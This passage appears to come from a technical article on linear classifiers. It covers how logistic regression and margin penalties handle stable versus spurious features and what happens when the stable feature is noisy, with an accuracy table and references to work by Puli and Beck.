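The data have one feature that determines the label exactly and many noise features, but no shortcut. In the limit of large data sets, logistic regression without a penalty ignores the noise if the number of features is less than half the number of examples. Above this threshold, a linear boundary can separate the training data whatever the labels are, and the classifier starts to use the noise. With a penalty, the threshold doubles, so the classifier is perfect as long as there are fewer features than examples. The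 proof uses the same argument as for least squares.

Between the two limits, a weak penalty takes a long time to have an effect. The classifier first fits the noise and makes many test errors, then slowly turns towards the stable feature and reaches perfect accuracy. A weaker penalty lengthens the delay, so stopping training as soon as the training accuracy reached 100% would miss the improvement.

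### When the stable feature is imperfect

These guarantees all require a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly. Suppose instead that the stable feature is the label plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and that the spurious feature still agrees with the label 90% of the time. With no other features and a very large training set, least squares gives the stable feature a weight of 0.26, and the spurious feature contributes 0.59 to the score.

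| Classifier | Accuracy, correlation as in training | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both features | 91% | 20% |
| Stable feature alone | 84% | 84% |

The training data favour the first classifier because the spurious feature helps predict the label in them. Neither more data from the same setting nor longer training would change this. To prefer the second classifier, we would have to know that the correlation might reverse, or have training data from several settings in which it differs.

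Less noise does less harm. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a stable weight of 0.59 and a spurious contribution of 0.33, so the stable feature usually outweighs the spurious one when they disagree. Equal-margin training can still be useful if the stable feature is nearly perfect. Puli and colleagues mention that some labels in CivilComments are ambiguous, so this data set may have no perfect stable feature, yet margin control did better there than ordinary training.

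Noise in the stable feature can also make equal margins worse than large ones when there is no shortcut. Beck and colleagues show that the accuracy of their penalised classifier does not depend on the scale of the other features. If those features become a thousand times smaller, the classifier makes their weights a thousand times larger and still uses them to even out the margins. A maximum-margin classifier keeps its weights small, so it largely ignores features that hardly vary. In their calculations for normally distributed data, the penalty improves accuracy only if the noise in the other features exceeds a threshold that depends on the noise in the stable feature.
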